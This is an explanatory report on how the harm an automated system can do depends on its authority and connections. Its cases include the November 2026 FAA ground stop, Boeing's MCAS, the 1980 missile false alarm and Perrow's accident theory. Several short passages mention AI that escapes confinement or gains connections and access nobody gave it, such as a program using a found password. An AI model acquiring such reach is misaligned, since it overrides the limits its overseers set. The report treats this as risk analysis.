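# How the Consequences of Automated Systems Depend on What They Are Connected To

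## The question and the terms it needs

Automated systems, from home thermostats to power line relays, run much of the machinery people depend on. They differ widely in how capable they are and in what their outputs affect. A chess program that plays better than any human can beat its opponent, while a float switch made from a few dollars' worth of parts can flood a town if it opens a dam's gates at the wrong moment.

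The question is whether the danger of an automated system depends more on its connections than on its own sophistication. The answer affects whether engineers and regulators should first limit what any system may switch or feed, however simple it is, or first address the most capable systems, whatever they are connected to. A failure in US air traffic control in November 2026 is a useful first case because a piece of ordinary network equipment set off disruption across the whole country.

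### The ground stop of November 13, 2026

On the afternoon of Friday, November 13, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures nationwide. The trouble had begun at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where a technician was installing a new router as part of a routine change from copper wire to fiber-optic line. The technician worked for L3Harris, the contractor that owns and operates the FAA's telecommunications network. A router passes data between parts of a network. This one acted as a kind of translator between old and new equipment, according to the Associated Press story that WSVN ran as *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*.

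Soon after the technician switched it on, the network began to fill with connection attempts, which are messages one machine sends to open a link to another. The FAA put the rate at about 1,000 every four to five seconds. Rebecca Guy, the FAA's technology chief, said two places were sending at a very high rate (The Vanguard USA, 2026, citing Tom's Hardware). One was in Arkansas, and the other was a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where a new router had been installed about three weeks before. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said two days later that the work in El Dorado had set off the router in Amarillo, which then overloaded routers at control centers around the country (The Straits Times, *US air travel disruptions continue into third day*). He said the routers that ran into trouble dated from 2001 and were obsolete by 2006.

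This network carries radar pictures and radio links. Both became intermittent at 17 of the 22 regional centers that direct high-altitude traffic, at times on the primary and backup lines alike. Several of the facilities that handle approaches to airports also had trouble. According to EconoTimes' *FAA Tallies 12,462 Flight Cancellations Amid U.S. Network Disruption* (2026), the fault began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, the order to stop departures took effect at 3:54, and the FAA lifted it at 8:15. Some accounts say four hours and others nearly five, probably because they count from different starting times. L3Harris steadied the network by blocking both sites, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, and the FAA disabled the broadcasting function on the two routers and on about 60 similar ones.

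Some 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the order came, and all of them landed safely. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout, and air traffic controllers and pilots used those. Business Standard's *US aviation shutdown explained* notes that flights already under way could continue to their destinations or divert to alternates. The stop also helped by keeping most new traffic on the ground while the number of aircraft in the air fell with every landing. The FAA ordered the stop as a precaution, so most of the harm that followed came from a human decision to accept delays rather than risk a collision.

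The extent of the disruption is harder to establish because the counts disagree. The FAA reported about 12,462 cancellations for the day, while the flight-tracking company FlightAware counted 9,132. Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* cites the FlightAware figure from ABC News. The FAA's total covers all operators and includes 9,082 cancellations by the major airlines, only 50 fewer than FlightAware's count. The most likely explanation, inferred from these figures, is that FlightAware's count largely leaves out the smaller operators. The FAA also cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause every cancellation in its total. The delay counts differ even more, with press reports attributing both 7,030 and nearly 25,000 delays for the same day to FlightAware.

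The disruption continued through the weekend while airlines moved aircraft and crews back into place. By November 15, cancellations had passed 17,000, according to data providers cited in The Straits Times' *US flight cancellations top 17,000 in worst tech-related outage*. That was slightly more than in Southwest Airlines' 2022 scheduling collapse, and the travel app Flighty ranked the outage as the worst technology failure for US flight cancellations in 35 years.

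### Who says what went wrong

On December 1, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave a House subcommittee the agency's fullest explanation. The L3Harris technician had first tried and failed to install the router on October 21. He had trouble again on November 13 because the primary fiber line had a fault he did not know about, and the router could not configure itself properly. He forced the installation through, which Bedford said caused "a cascading event on a backup copper line" and a flood of signals that spread through the network.

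Duffy told a Senate subcommittee a day later that L3Harris had misconfigured the router, creating a "loop of data". He called it "our vendor's error", as KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* reports, and said the router itself was sound. On November 30, L3Harris had instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent copper-to-fiber upgrade, and said it had asked the manufacturer for a software change. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new Juniper routers, answered that nobody had asked it for one and that the device had worked as the installer configured it. Cisco, which made the older routers, has not commented.

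These accounts disagree more about blame than about how the failure happened. A damaged line can spoil a configuration, a bad configuration can expose an incompatibility, and a router can follow its settings exactly while flooding everything around it. All the accounts include a flood of messages, and Bedford conceded that the network's design contained "a dormant vulnerability". He also told the subcommittee that a router had caused a similar outage in 2009, without a nationwide grounding, and that he doubted the safeguards adopted afterward had worked, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*.

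The root-cause analysis behind Bedford's testimony is preliminary, and the FAA is still looking for similar flaws elsewhere in its system. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate how L3Harris managed the network and to audit the FAA's oversight of the company. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* attributes the request to doubts about how L3Harris tested the equipment beforehand, did the work, and monitored the network. Duffy says the company has not handed over its logs, but L3Harris says FAA officials began reading them at its headquarters on November 14. The FAA has suspended further installations. L3Harris had installed 400 of the new routers, only 69 of which were in operation, and FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* puts the number still expected to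 change over at more than 3,600.

### The terms

A controller, such as a thermostat, is a device or program that reads signals and issues commands to something else. (This report always calls the people who direct aircraft "air traffic controllers", using the full name.) A sensor supplies the signals, like the thermometer inside the thermostat, and an actuator carries out the commands, like the valve that lets gas into the boiler. When the effects of the commands come back to the sensor, the system forms a feedback loop. The boiler warms the room, the thermometer registers the change, and the thermostat shuts the valve, which keeps the temperature steady. Other loops amplify, as when a microphone is too near its own loudspeaker and a quiet sound grows into a howl. The messages in Duffy's account, which circulated until they swamped the network, are closer to this amplifying kind of loop.

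Air traffic control is also a feedback loop, and it includes people. Radar senses where an aircraft is, the network carries the picture to an air traffic controller, the radio carries an instruction back, the pilot turns the aircraft, and radar senses the new position. The El Dorado router was a controller only in the limited sense that it directed data, and it gave no orders to aircraft. It did its damage by feeding the network that connects radar to the air traffic controller.

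A controller's authority is the range and size of the effects that its designers enabled its commands to have. A bedroom light switch has authority over one lamp, and the main breaker has authority over the whole house, though the breaker is no more sophisticated than the switch. The worst-case damage is the most harm that someone hostile could do with that authority. Turning off the bedroom lamp would at worst make someone stub a toe in the dark, while turning off the main breaker could also stop a medical ventilator.

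People can misjudge how far effects will travel. When senators asked why the work in El Dorado had gone ahead on a busy Friday afternoon, Duffy answered that his department had expected "limited to no impact on the national airspace" from such a remote site. But the site's geographic remoteness evidently did not isolate it from the network.

Coupling is how strongly one part of a system drives another. It is tight when the link has so little delay, slack or substitute that a change in one part forces a change in the other before anyone can step in. Cars traveling nose to tail at highway speed are tightly coupled, and leaving a long gap between them loosens the coupling. Complex interaction means that parts affect each other in ways that are unplanned, hidden or hard for operators to understand at the time. For example, a kettle can trip a fuse and cause the freezer in the garage to thaw because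 an electrician put both on one circuit years ago. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents on the combination of tight coupling and complex interaction.

A cascade is a sequence of failures in which each makes the next more likely. For example, a crash closes a highway, the diverted cars jam the side roads, and the jam holds up the tow truck. In a common-cause failure, several parts fail together because they share a component, supplier, setting or flaw, like two flashlights with batteries from the same bad packet. By Duffy's account, the November accident was a cascade that spread from El Dorado to Amarillo to the control centers. There was also a risk of common-cause failure, because about 60 similar routers shared a function that might have flooded the network in the same way. The FAA turned the function off on all of them before learning whether it would.

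Sophistication is how capable, general and autonomous a controller is. The number of parts or lines of code is a poor guide to it. A robot that could tidy any room on request would be far more sophisticated than a washing machine that can only wash, even if the washing machine ran a longer program. Reach is a system's ability to obtain connections and effects that nobody gave it. A dog that has learned to open the garden gate has some reach, as does a program that finds a password and uses it to log in to another machine. A thermostat has none. The El Dorado router did not need any, because the paths its messages took were already there.

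Three more terms apply where automation meets physical equipment. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes such as power, water and manufacturing. The term covers an office block's heating system but not its payroll software. A protection system automatically disconnects or shuts down a part to prevent damage to it, as a household circuit breaker does. A fallback is a manual or simpler way to run a system when its automation is unavailable, like the stairs beside an elevator. The surviving radio frequencies served as the fallback on November 13.

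### The question, stated exactly

*H*(*d*, *c*) is the harm that follows when a device *d* has the connections *c*. We can compare harms by changing the connections while keeping the device the same, or by changing the device while keeping the connections the same. Connected to the FAA's network, the faulty El Dorado router contributed to thousands of canceled flights. On a test bench, the same router would have flooded nothing important, and in a small office it might have interrupted email for an afternoon. A better router on the FAA's network might have detected the bad line and shut itself off, avoiding the disruption. A program directed by an attacker, with the same connections, might have started the flood at a worse hour or kept it going after the first attempts to stop it.

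Both changes affect the harm. The question is which affects it more over the range of devices and connections that people actually use, and "more" can mean several things. Reach complicates the question, because a device that can acquire new connections can change *c* after the experimenter has set it.

The link to the national network helps explain why the faulty router installation behind the ground stop did national damage, but not why the installation went wrong. Technicians had installed the same type of router on the same FAA network at least 68 times before without trouble, and all those installations had the same link. Nothing in the ground stop was sophisticated, and Bedford said early on that there was no evidence of any AI-related problem, as Berger and Rose (2026) report in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*. TPR's *FAA head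 details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) compares it with the previous nationwide stop, in 2023, which had an even simpler cause. Contract workers had deleted critical files in the system that alerts pilots to hazards. Both cases are known because the harm was large, so they do not prove that connections determine the consequences of a failure.

That difference matters because "danger" may mean the worst possible harm or the expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. If we attribute all of the FAA's 12,462 cancellations to the El Dorado router and average them over that installation and the 68 before it, the result is about 180 cancellations per installation. The worst case is about seventy times larger. One bad result in 69 installations is far too little data to estimate the true rate, but it is enough to show that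 the two quantities differ.

Worst case and expected harm can also rank machines in opposite orders. Suppose one machine has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing 1,000 people, and another has a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of killing one person. The first machine's worst case is a thousand times greater, but the second causes ten times as many expected deaths, 0.01 a year against 0.001. Connections most obviously affect the worst case, since a device whose outputs reach nothing can't harm anything through them. Expected harm also depends on how often the device fails or falls into the wrong hands, and there its own design matters much more.

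## What a system controls and the most harm that allows

The most harm a device can do depends on what its commands can change, so estimating that harm starts with the device's authority. Authority has five parts: what the commands affect, how large the effect can be, how quickly it happens, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether a person can intervene before a command takes effect.

A hospital syringe pump, which pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, is a simple example. It acts on one patient's bloodstream, and the amount of drug in the syringe limits the effect. The motor's top speed determines whether the syringe empties in a minute or an hour, and so whether a nurse is likely to notice in time. Only some drugs have an antidote. A nurse may have to confirm each dose, or the pump may run on its own schedule. The hospital can reduce the worst possible harm by changing any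 of these factors without changing the pump's program, for example by filling the syringe with a weaker solution.

A system's possible effect is easy to underestimate when it can repeat commands. If a pump gives at most one dose per command but accepts any number of commands, the system controlling it can empty the syringe.

### A framework for the system around the controller

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, set out a way to work through these questions before anything fails. They wrote it for AI, but they treat the AI as one component of a larger system, and most of their steps apply equally well to a float switch. (They rate the AI's own autonomy and its potential to escape confinement separately.)

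The analyst first lists the controller's targets, from small scale to large. In a chemical plant, the target could be the electrical signal that leaves the controller, the valve that the signal moves, the flow through the valve, or the reaction downstream. The analyst repeats the next steps for every target, because each has its own consequences and someone who considers only the valve may miss what happens in the reaction.

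For each thing the system controls, the analyst estimates the most damage a hostile person could do with it, including injuries and other harms as well as financial losses. Williams and Yampolskiy imagine a hostile person because the worst conceivable malfunction would be absurdly unlikely. They treat the estimate as an upper limit, since most failures are accidents and do far less damage than an enemy would. Of the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures, they counted only eight that involved any malicious intent.

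People who agree on the method can still reach very different estimates of the most harm a system could do. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of a component that controls cooling in a nuclear plant. One analyst might expect to lose at most a day of production, because the backup cooling will take over. Another might assume that the backup fails too and that the whole reactor core is lost. A third might assume that the containment building also fails, and count millions of people in the surrounding area. These estimates differ only in how many safeguards the analyst assumes will fail. If the backup were independent, a hostile person who controlled only the cooling component could not disable it, and the lowest estimate would be right. One of the higher estimates would be closer if the backup shared a power supply or a sensor with the main system. An estimate of worst-case damage is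 therefore hard to use unless the analyst states which safeguards are assumed to work.

Williams and Yampolskiy next rate how prone the surroundings are to accidents that operators can't follow, using a grid of coupling against interaction adapted from Perrow's work. They propose scoring both from 1 to 5, but the grid has only three levels of each. With low coupling, the risk is low when interactions are linear (simple and predictable) or moderate, and medium when they are complex. With medium coupling, the ratings in the same order are low, medium and high. With high coupling, they are medium, high and catastrophic.

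A further table combines energy with what Williams and Yampolskiy call the knowledge gap, which is the gap between how well people understand a technology and how widely they use it. Household appliances and computers count as low energy, transportation and small factories as medium, and nuclear power and space travel as high. The result is a level of damage and an indication of who might suffer it:

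| Energy | Small or medium knowledge gap | Large knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low damage, reaching staff and users | Medium damage, reaching future generations |
| Medium | Medium damage, reaching bystanders | High damage, reaching future generations |
| High | High damage, reaching bystanders | Catastrophic damage, reaching future generations |

The two ratings can differ sharply. Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew after users manipulated it into producing hate speech. Williams and Yampolskiy rate it catastrophic on the coupling grid because social networks are both tightly connected and complex. But they give it the lowest rating in the energy table, and the worst harm they list is damage to Microsoft's reputation, so "catastrophic" on the grid evidently doesn't mean many casualties.

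Energy is also only a rough guide to damage. In another example, the fictional spaceship computer HAL 9000 controls the life support. Life support gets the lowest damage rating in the energy table because it uses little energy and engineers understand it well, but the separate estimate of worst-case damage includes the deaths of the crew and the loss of a mission worth billions.

Four last scores describe the chance that a person will step in before a malfunction becomes an accident:

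- Time delay is how long an output takes to have a significant effect, to the nearest order of magnitude (seconds, minutes, hours).
- Observability runs from 0, for a system whose inner state nobody can see, to 5, for one that anyone can easily understand.
- Human attention is the number of hours a day that someone spends watching when nothing seems wrong, or the interval between checks if nobody watches regularly.
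- Correctability runs from 0, when operators can do nothing about a failure, to 5, when correcting it is trivial.

Williams and Yampolskiy base their recommendations on the scores. If the delay is very short and people can't see or aren't watching what happens, they recommend adding a monitor, unless the effects are trivial. If operators can neither correct the system nor take it offline, they recommend a backup that does not use AI. They also recommend conventional safeguards and human oversight wherever the possible damage is high, even if the controller is simple. Their example is the welding robot, which has several layers of protection because it can badly injure someone.

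### One temperature controller in two places

The same simple thermostat could run a room heater in a house or a pump that sends cooling water to the reactor in a nuclear plant. The scores in this table are illustrative and would vary with the house and the plant.

| | Room heater | Reactor cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Heater, room temperature, pipes, occupants | Pump, water flow, core temperature, containment, surrounding area |
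| Worst-case damage | Burst pipes, or the death of a frail occupant | From a lost day of production to a regional disaster, depending on the backups |
| Coupling and interaction | Low and linear: low risk | High and complex: catastrophic risk |
| Energy and knowledge gap | Low and small: low damage to users | High and small: high damage to bystanders |
| Time delay | Hours | Seconds to minutes |
| Observability | 5 | 2 |
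| Human attention | Whenever someone is home | 24 hours a day |
| Correctability | 5 | 2 |

The hostile person in the house would probably leave the heater off on the coldest night of the year. (The table assumes that a separate cutout prevents overheating, which could otherwise start a fire.) The damage could be serious, but a room takes hours to cool, and the occupants can feel it cooling and plug in another heater or go to a neighbor's house.

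The reactor's operators have fewer options when something goes wrong, because its fuel keeps giving off heat after they shut it down. They can't switch everything off while they decide what to do. They also have to infer the state of the core from instruments, which may mislead them. Williams and Yampolskiy mention that two pressure gauges gave conflicting information during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and added to the confusion.

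The device is as sophisticated in the plant as in the house, so the difference in worst-case damage comes entirely from what it controls. The difference in actual risk is probably smaller, because staff monitor the plant from a control room and its designers would add backup pumps. People usually add safeguards when they give a simple controller authority over something dangerous, so accident records tend to understate the effect of that authority by itself.

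### The robot vacuum that exceeded its estimate

Williams and Yampolskiy also applied their framework to the Roomba, a robot vacuum. They considered two targets, the robot's movement and the cleanliness of the floor. They thought a malicious person who controlled the movement might knock over some furniture and wreck the robot by driving it down the stairs or into water, and they put the maximum damage at about $200. They put the maximum damage from control of the floor's cleanliness at zero, since a dirty floor is only an inconvenience. They rated the energy as low and the knowledge gap as small, and gave correctability the top score of 5.

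In a footnote, they add that a similar robot had tangled itself in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, causing pain, and that paramedics had to free the sleeper. They acknowledge that this exceeded the harm they had thought possible. They say it happened after they wrote the section, but the newspaper story they cite dates from 2015, six years before their paper, so a search of past incidents could have found it.

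The hostile person didn't help here because the analysts had given him only furniture, stairs and water to work with. Once a sleeping person is on the list of targets, the injury is an obvious possibility. Williams and Yampolskiy note elsewhere in the case study that the robot could kill a very small pet, but the $200 estimate doesn't seem to include this. An estimate made this way is the worst outcome that anyone thought of. If that outcome is possible, the true maximum must be at least as bad, so the estimate is a lower bound on the maximum harm, even though people use it as an upper bound.

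Physical limits are a better basis for estimating the most harm a system can do than a list of scenarios. A robot's weight, speed and motor power limit how hard it can hit or pull, whatever anyone does with it. But they limit only the energy the robot supplies. If it pushes a lit candle against a curtain, the fire gets its energy from the burning house.

The error about the vacuum was small in absolute terms, and the framework's other scores still indicated that the machine was low-risk. A similar omission in the analysis of a chemical plant or an airliner could lead to hundreds of deaths.

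A list of the things a system controls does not show the most harm it can do if the system can gain control of others. Williams and Yampolskiy wrote in 2021 that harm done by AI "is limited to power that we put directly in their control." This is true only of systems like a thermostat or a robot vacuum, which cannot extend their own control.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous version of the 737, and under some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing countered this partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS read the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the angle was too high, it moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It was very simple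 by the standards of aircraft software, and could not plan, learn or do anything except move the stabilizer.

Boeing gave MCAS more control over the stabilizer during development. According to AVweb's *Boeing Made MAX MCAS More Aggressive In Late Development*, the initial design could move the stabilizer 0.6 degrees in 10 seconds, while the delivered version could move it 2.5 degrees in the same time. That is about four times as far, and about a seventh of the stabilizer's full range of 17 degrees. The larger figure applied at low speeds, and the limit at high speeds hardly changed. The original concept also used several kinds of sensors to prevent false activation, but in the delivered version, bad data from a single angle-of-attack sensor could activate MCAS.

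MCAS lacked the most important limit, a cap on how far its repeated commands could move the stabilizer in total. Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS would act again five seconds later. The FAA (2020) explains in its review of the aircraft that each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount regardless of its current position. Several commands could therefore move it too far for the pilots to counteract with the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the stabilizer that they move with the control column. If nobody countered any of them, twenty activations at the 2.5-degree maximum would add up to 50 degrees, about three times the stabilizer's full range. At the original 0.6 degrees, they would still add up to 12 degrees. The larger increment gave pilots less time, but the lack of a limit on the total mattered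 at either setting.

This happened twice. In October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the crew countered each input until the last few, which they only partly undid. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. In March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right one shortly after takeoff. The crew appear to have cut power to the stabilizer motor, which stopped MCAS, but the stabilizer was still tilted nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that they later restored the power. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died in the crash. These details come from *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report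 by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transportation accidents.

A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. They noticed that the aircraft was repeatedly trimming itself nose-down, cut the power to the stabilizer motor, adjusted the stabilizer by hand, and landed safely. MCAS had the same authority and the same bad data on both flights, so much of the difference in outcome came from how the crews responded to its commands.

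Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would recognize an unintended MCAS activation and act immediately, so their safety assessment classed it as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". They judged repeated activations no worse than a single one because they assumed pilots would fully correct each one. The simulator tests moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, but according to the NTSB, they did not simulate the failed sensor that triggered the movement. On the real flights, the failed sensor also caused false airspeed and altitude readings and set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Pilots had to deal with all of these at the same time.

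Boeing would have rated the system differently if it had asked what a hostile person could do with control of it. Such a person could have pushed the nose down again each time the pilots corrected it, until they fell behind and the aircraft crashed, killing everyone aboard. Boeing instead rated what would happen if the pilots responded as expected. That is a legitimate thing to estimate, but the rating did not show how much depended on the pilots.

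Not everyone who needed to know about the increase in MCAS's authority learned of it. AVweb says that Boeing failed to inform the FAA and even its own test pilots. According to Insurance Journal (2020), however, the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing did not point out the revisions to the FAA's certification engineers, but that the agency's flight-test staff knew MCAS had a greater range. The FAA official who approved removing MCAS from the pilots' manuals said that nobody had told him or her about the changes.

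The MCAS redesign reduced both the chance of a false activation and the damage one could do. The FAA required the software to compare both sensors, so that one bad reading would no longer trigger MCAS. It limited MCAS to one activation each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it capped the total movement so that pilots always keep enough elevator control to fly the aircraft. It also required that safe flight after a stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. The sensor check alone would probably have prevented MCAS from activating on either of the flights that crashed, but the cap also limits the damage from failures that the check misses.

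### The false alarm of June 1980

In the early hours of June 3, 1980, screens at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. But officers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command responsible for missile warning, saw no sign of an attack in the data from the satellites and radars themselves, and the alert ended. The same thing happened three days later.

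Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip in the equipment that sent warning messages from NORAD to other command posts. To show that the lines were working, the equipment constantly sent messages in which the number of missiles was zero. The failed chip occasionally replaced a 0 with a 2.

The warning equipment could put numbers on screens but could not launch anything. People had to decide how to respond, and a launch required an order from the president. An attacker who controlled the chip could have displayed any number of missiles at any moment, but could not have launched a real one. On Lion Air Flight 610, by contrast, a bad reading caused the stabilizer to move before anyone had judged whether the reading was correct.

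Yet because of the false numbers, crews sat in nuclear-armed bombers with the engines running, which an adversary could have seen as preparation for an attack. The equipment had influence, meaning that its outputs changed events by changing what people did. Two alarms that ended safely are also weak evidence of how reliably people would reject a false one, especially during a crisis when they already expected an attack.

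### Influence without authority

In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) identify the main concern as automation bias, a tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment. In a crisis, people may surrender that judgment altogether. Poorly designed automation can make this worse by hiding how a warning system reached its result. They also argue that good automation could help by processing information faster, leaving leaders more time to decide.

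How often people follow a system's advice is a poor measure of its influence. Suppose a program recommends 10,000 drug doses a year, of which 100 are dangerous, and a pharmacist approves 9,900 of them. If the 100 she rejects are the dangerous ones, no patient is harmed. If she rejects 100 at random, she will on average catch one dangerous dose and let 99 through. Her approval rate is 99 percent in both cases. The harm depends on how often she accepts wrong advice, which a hospital can measure by including deliberately wrong recommendations in a test.

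Williams and Yampolskiy recognize that an AI may act by informing people rather than by moving machinery, and they warn that a program limited to social media can still do damage. But none of their four intervention scores measures how readily people accept bad advice. A system with hours of delay and an attentive operator could score well on all four and still cause harm if the operator believed its bad advice.

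To reject bad advice, people need time, the power to refuse, and another source of information. In June 1980, the officers could check the screens against the satellites and radars. The Lion Air pilots had accurate readings on the right side of the cockpit, but they had to work out which side to believe while the aircraft kept pushing its nose down. When people have neither the time nor a way to check, the safest estimate of an advisory system's worst-case damage assumes that it can carry out its own advice.

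## Tight coupling and complex interaction

The officers who rejected the false missile warning of June 1980 had time to check it against other data. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some systems leave their operators without the time or understanding to prevent serious accidents, which are therefore inevitable. His theory is the best-known attempt to explain accidents by how a system's parts are connected rather than by their quality.

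### Perrow's two properties

Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) describes a tightly coupled process as one that cannot be delayed, has steps in a fixed order, can reach its goal by only one method, and has little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. If an oven breaks, a cook can finish a stew on the stove or leave it until tomorrow, but cannot save a half-risen soufflé.

Tightly coupled systems can have only the backups and substitutes that their designers built in, while people working with loosely coupled systems can often find substitutes that nobody planned. The difference matters most in a failure that the designers did not foresee, because they will not have built in a backup for it.

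Signs of complex interaction include parts that sit close together, components that serve several functions at once, feedback loops, and controls that affect one another. Operators infer the system's state from instruments, and nobody fully understands the process. Perrow calls the opposite kind of system linear. On an assembly line, for example, a breakdown stops the stations after it, and anyone can see why. A chemical plant, by contrast, may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one. This saves fuel, but a fault in the later stage can then disrupt the earlier one, which the operators thought was finished.

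Perrow placed systems on a chart of the two properties, using his own judgment rather than measurements:

| | Linear interaction | Complex interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, trade schools, post offices | Universities, research firms |

A dam is tightly coupled because a failure in one part quickly causes others to fail, but engineers can usually understand what is happening even when they can't stop it. A university is full of unexpected interactions, yet it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A system's coupling and complexity can also change. The jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced, and air traffic control became more loosely coupled when rules for separating aircraft became practical.

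The two properties overlap. A shortage of substitutes is on Perrow's lists for both. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) also points out that tight coupling leads to complex interaction, since a change in one part quickly affects many others. This overlap makes it difficult to measure how much each property contributes to accidents.

### What "normal" means

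Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which he counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. Following their training, the operators reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, which made things worse. More than half the core melted. According to Perrow, all of it could have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

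He calls this a system accident, in which several failures, perhaps all small, interact in a way nobody anticipated. It is "normal" because it comes from the nature of the system, though it may be very rare. Most accidents are component failure accidents, which involve a preventable failure of a part, a procedure or a person.

A plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 166 million possible sets of three. Nearly all these combinations are harmless, but engineers cannot test every one to find the harmful ones.

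But "inevitable" is a weak claim, because even a very unlikely accident will eventually happen given unlimited time. Suppose that each plant has a one-in-10,000 chance of a system accident every year. If 500 plants run for 20 years, the chance of at least one accident is about 63 percent. If the yearly chance is one in a million, the figure is about 1 percent. A regulator might reasonably accept the second risk and reject the first. Perrow's theory ranks systems by their vulnerability, but it does not provide the accident rates needed to make that decision.

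An accident also needs particular surroundings to become a catastrophe. In 1984, gas escaped from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same potential for harm, but none occurred under the other conditions present at Bhopal. Perrow lists some of these conditions, such as wind direction and a nearby population with no warning. When the Teton dam in the United States failed, residents had a few hours' warning, and only a few people died. How far people live from a plant and how soon they are warned can matter as much as anything inside it.

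Some systems combine complex interaction, tight coupling and the potential to kill hundreds of people at once. Perrow recommends abandoning them, cutting them back sharply, or redesigning them to be more linear and more loosely coupled. Redesign usually makes a system less efficient. He mentions Canada's nuclear reactors, which are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient.

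### Central or local control

In Perrow's theory, tight coupling and complex interaction also require conflicting kinds of control. In a tightly coupled system, events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole, so central control works best. When interactions are complex, only the operators close to the equipment can make sense of small, unexpected failures, and they need the freedom to act. A system with both properties needs central control and operator freedom at once, which Perrow thinks is difficult and perhaps impossible. He found that risky systems tended to err toward central control.

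The ground stop of November 13, 2026, shows one way to divide work between central and local control. The FAA halted departures centrally, while air traffic controllers at each facility worked with whichever radio frequencies they still had. The FAA could safely give its order without knowing the details at each facility, because an aircraft that stays on the ground cannot collide with one in the air. Nuclear plant operators have no equally simple order to give, because the fuel still needs cooling after a shutdown.

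### Connections, dependence and shared causes

Coupling is different from connectivity, which is only the number of links. Email connects billions of people loosely, because most messages can wait. A patient on a ventilator may have a single link to the hospital's power supply, but that link is very tight.

One system can contain both tight and loose links. Perrow classes air transport, including its traffic control, as complex and tightly coupled. Dulac and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers decoupled it, by dividing the airspace into sectors, limiting how the sectors interact, and keeping aircraft far enough apart that controllers can correct mistakes. The November failure supports both descriptions. Messages flooded the data network before anyone could stop them, but the aircraft had enough space and fuel to land safely. It is therefore more useful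 to ask how tightly each link is coupled than to ask about air traffic control as a whole.

Dependence can also be one-way or mutual. Streetlights depend on the power grid, which can run without them. If a gas-fired power station powers the pumps that deliver its gas, the station and the pumps depend on each other. A failure in either can then spread to the other and back, making both harder to restart.

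Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, give real examples of trouble that spread from one infrastructure to others, including the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 communications satellite and the California power crisis. They distinguish four kinds of interdependence:

- Physical: one system needs the material output of another, as a power station needs gas.
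- Cyber: one system needs information from another, as air traffic control needs its data network.
- Geographic: a local event can affect both systems because they are close together, as when a flood destroys a bridge that carries a power line and a telephone cable.
- Logical: the systems affect each other in some other way, often through a human decision, as when the FAA's order kept working aircraft on the ground.

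The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) notes that most analyses focus on physical and cyber links and neglect logical ones. A diagram of the November 13 events that showed only cables and routers would have left out the order that grounded the flights.

Geographic interdependence differs from the other kinds because neither system has to send anything to the other. When a power line and a telephone cable fail together because they share a bridge, this is a common-cause failure. Protecting one of them would not have saved the other, whereas in a cascade, protecting one part would also have saved the parts that failed because of it.

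Shared causes of failure can make a backup much less useful. Suppose two pumps each have a 1 percent chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as contaminated fuel, both fail about one time in 900. An engineer who assumed independence would understate the risk by a factor of about eleven.

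### One update and 8.5 million computers

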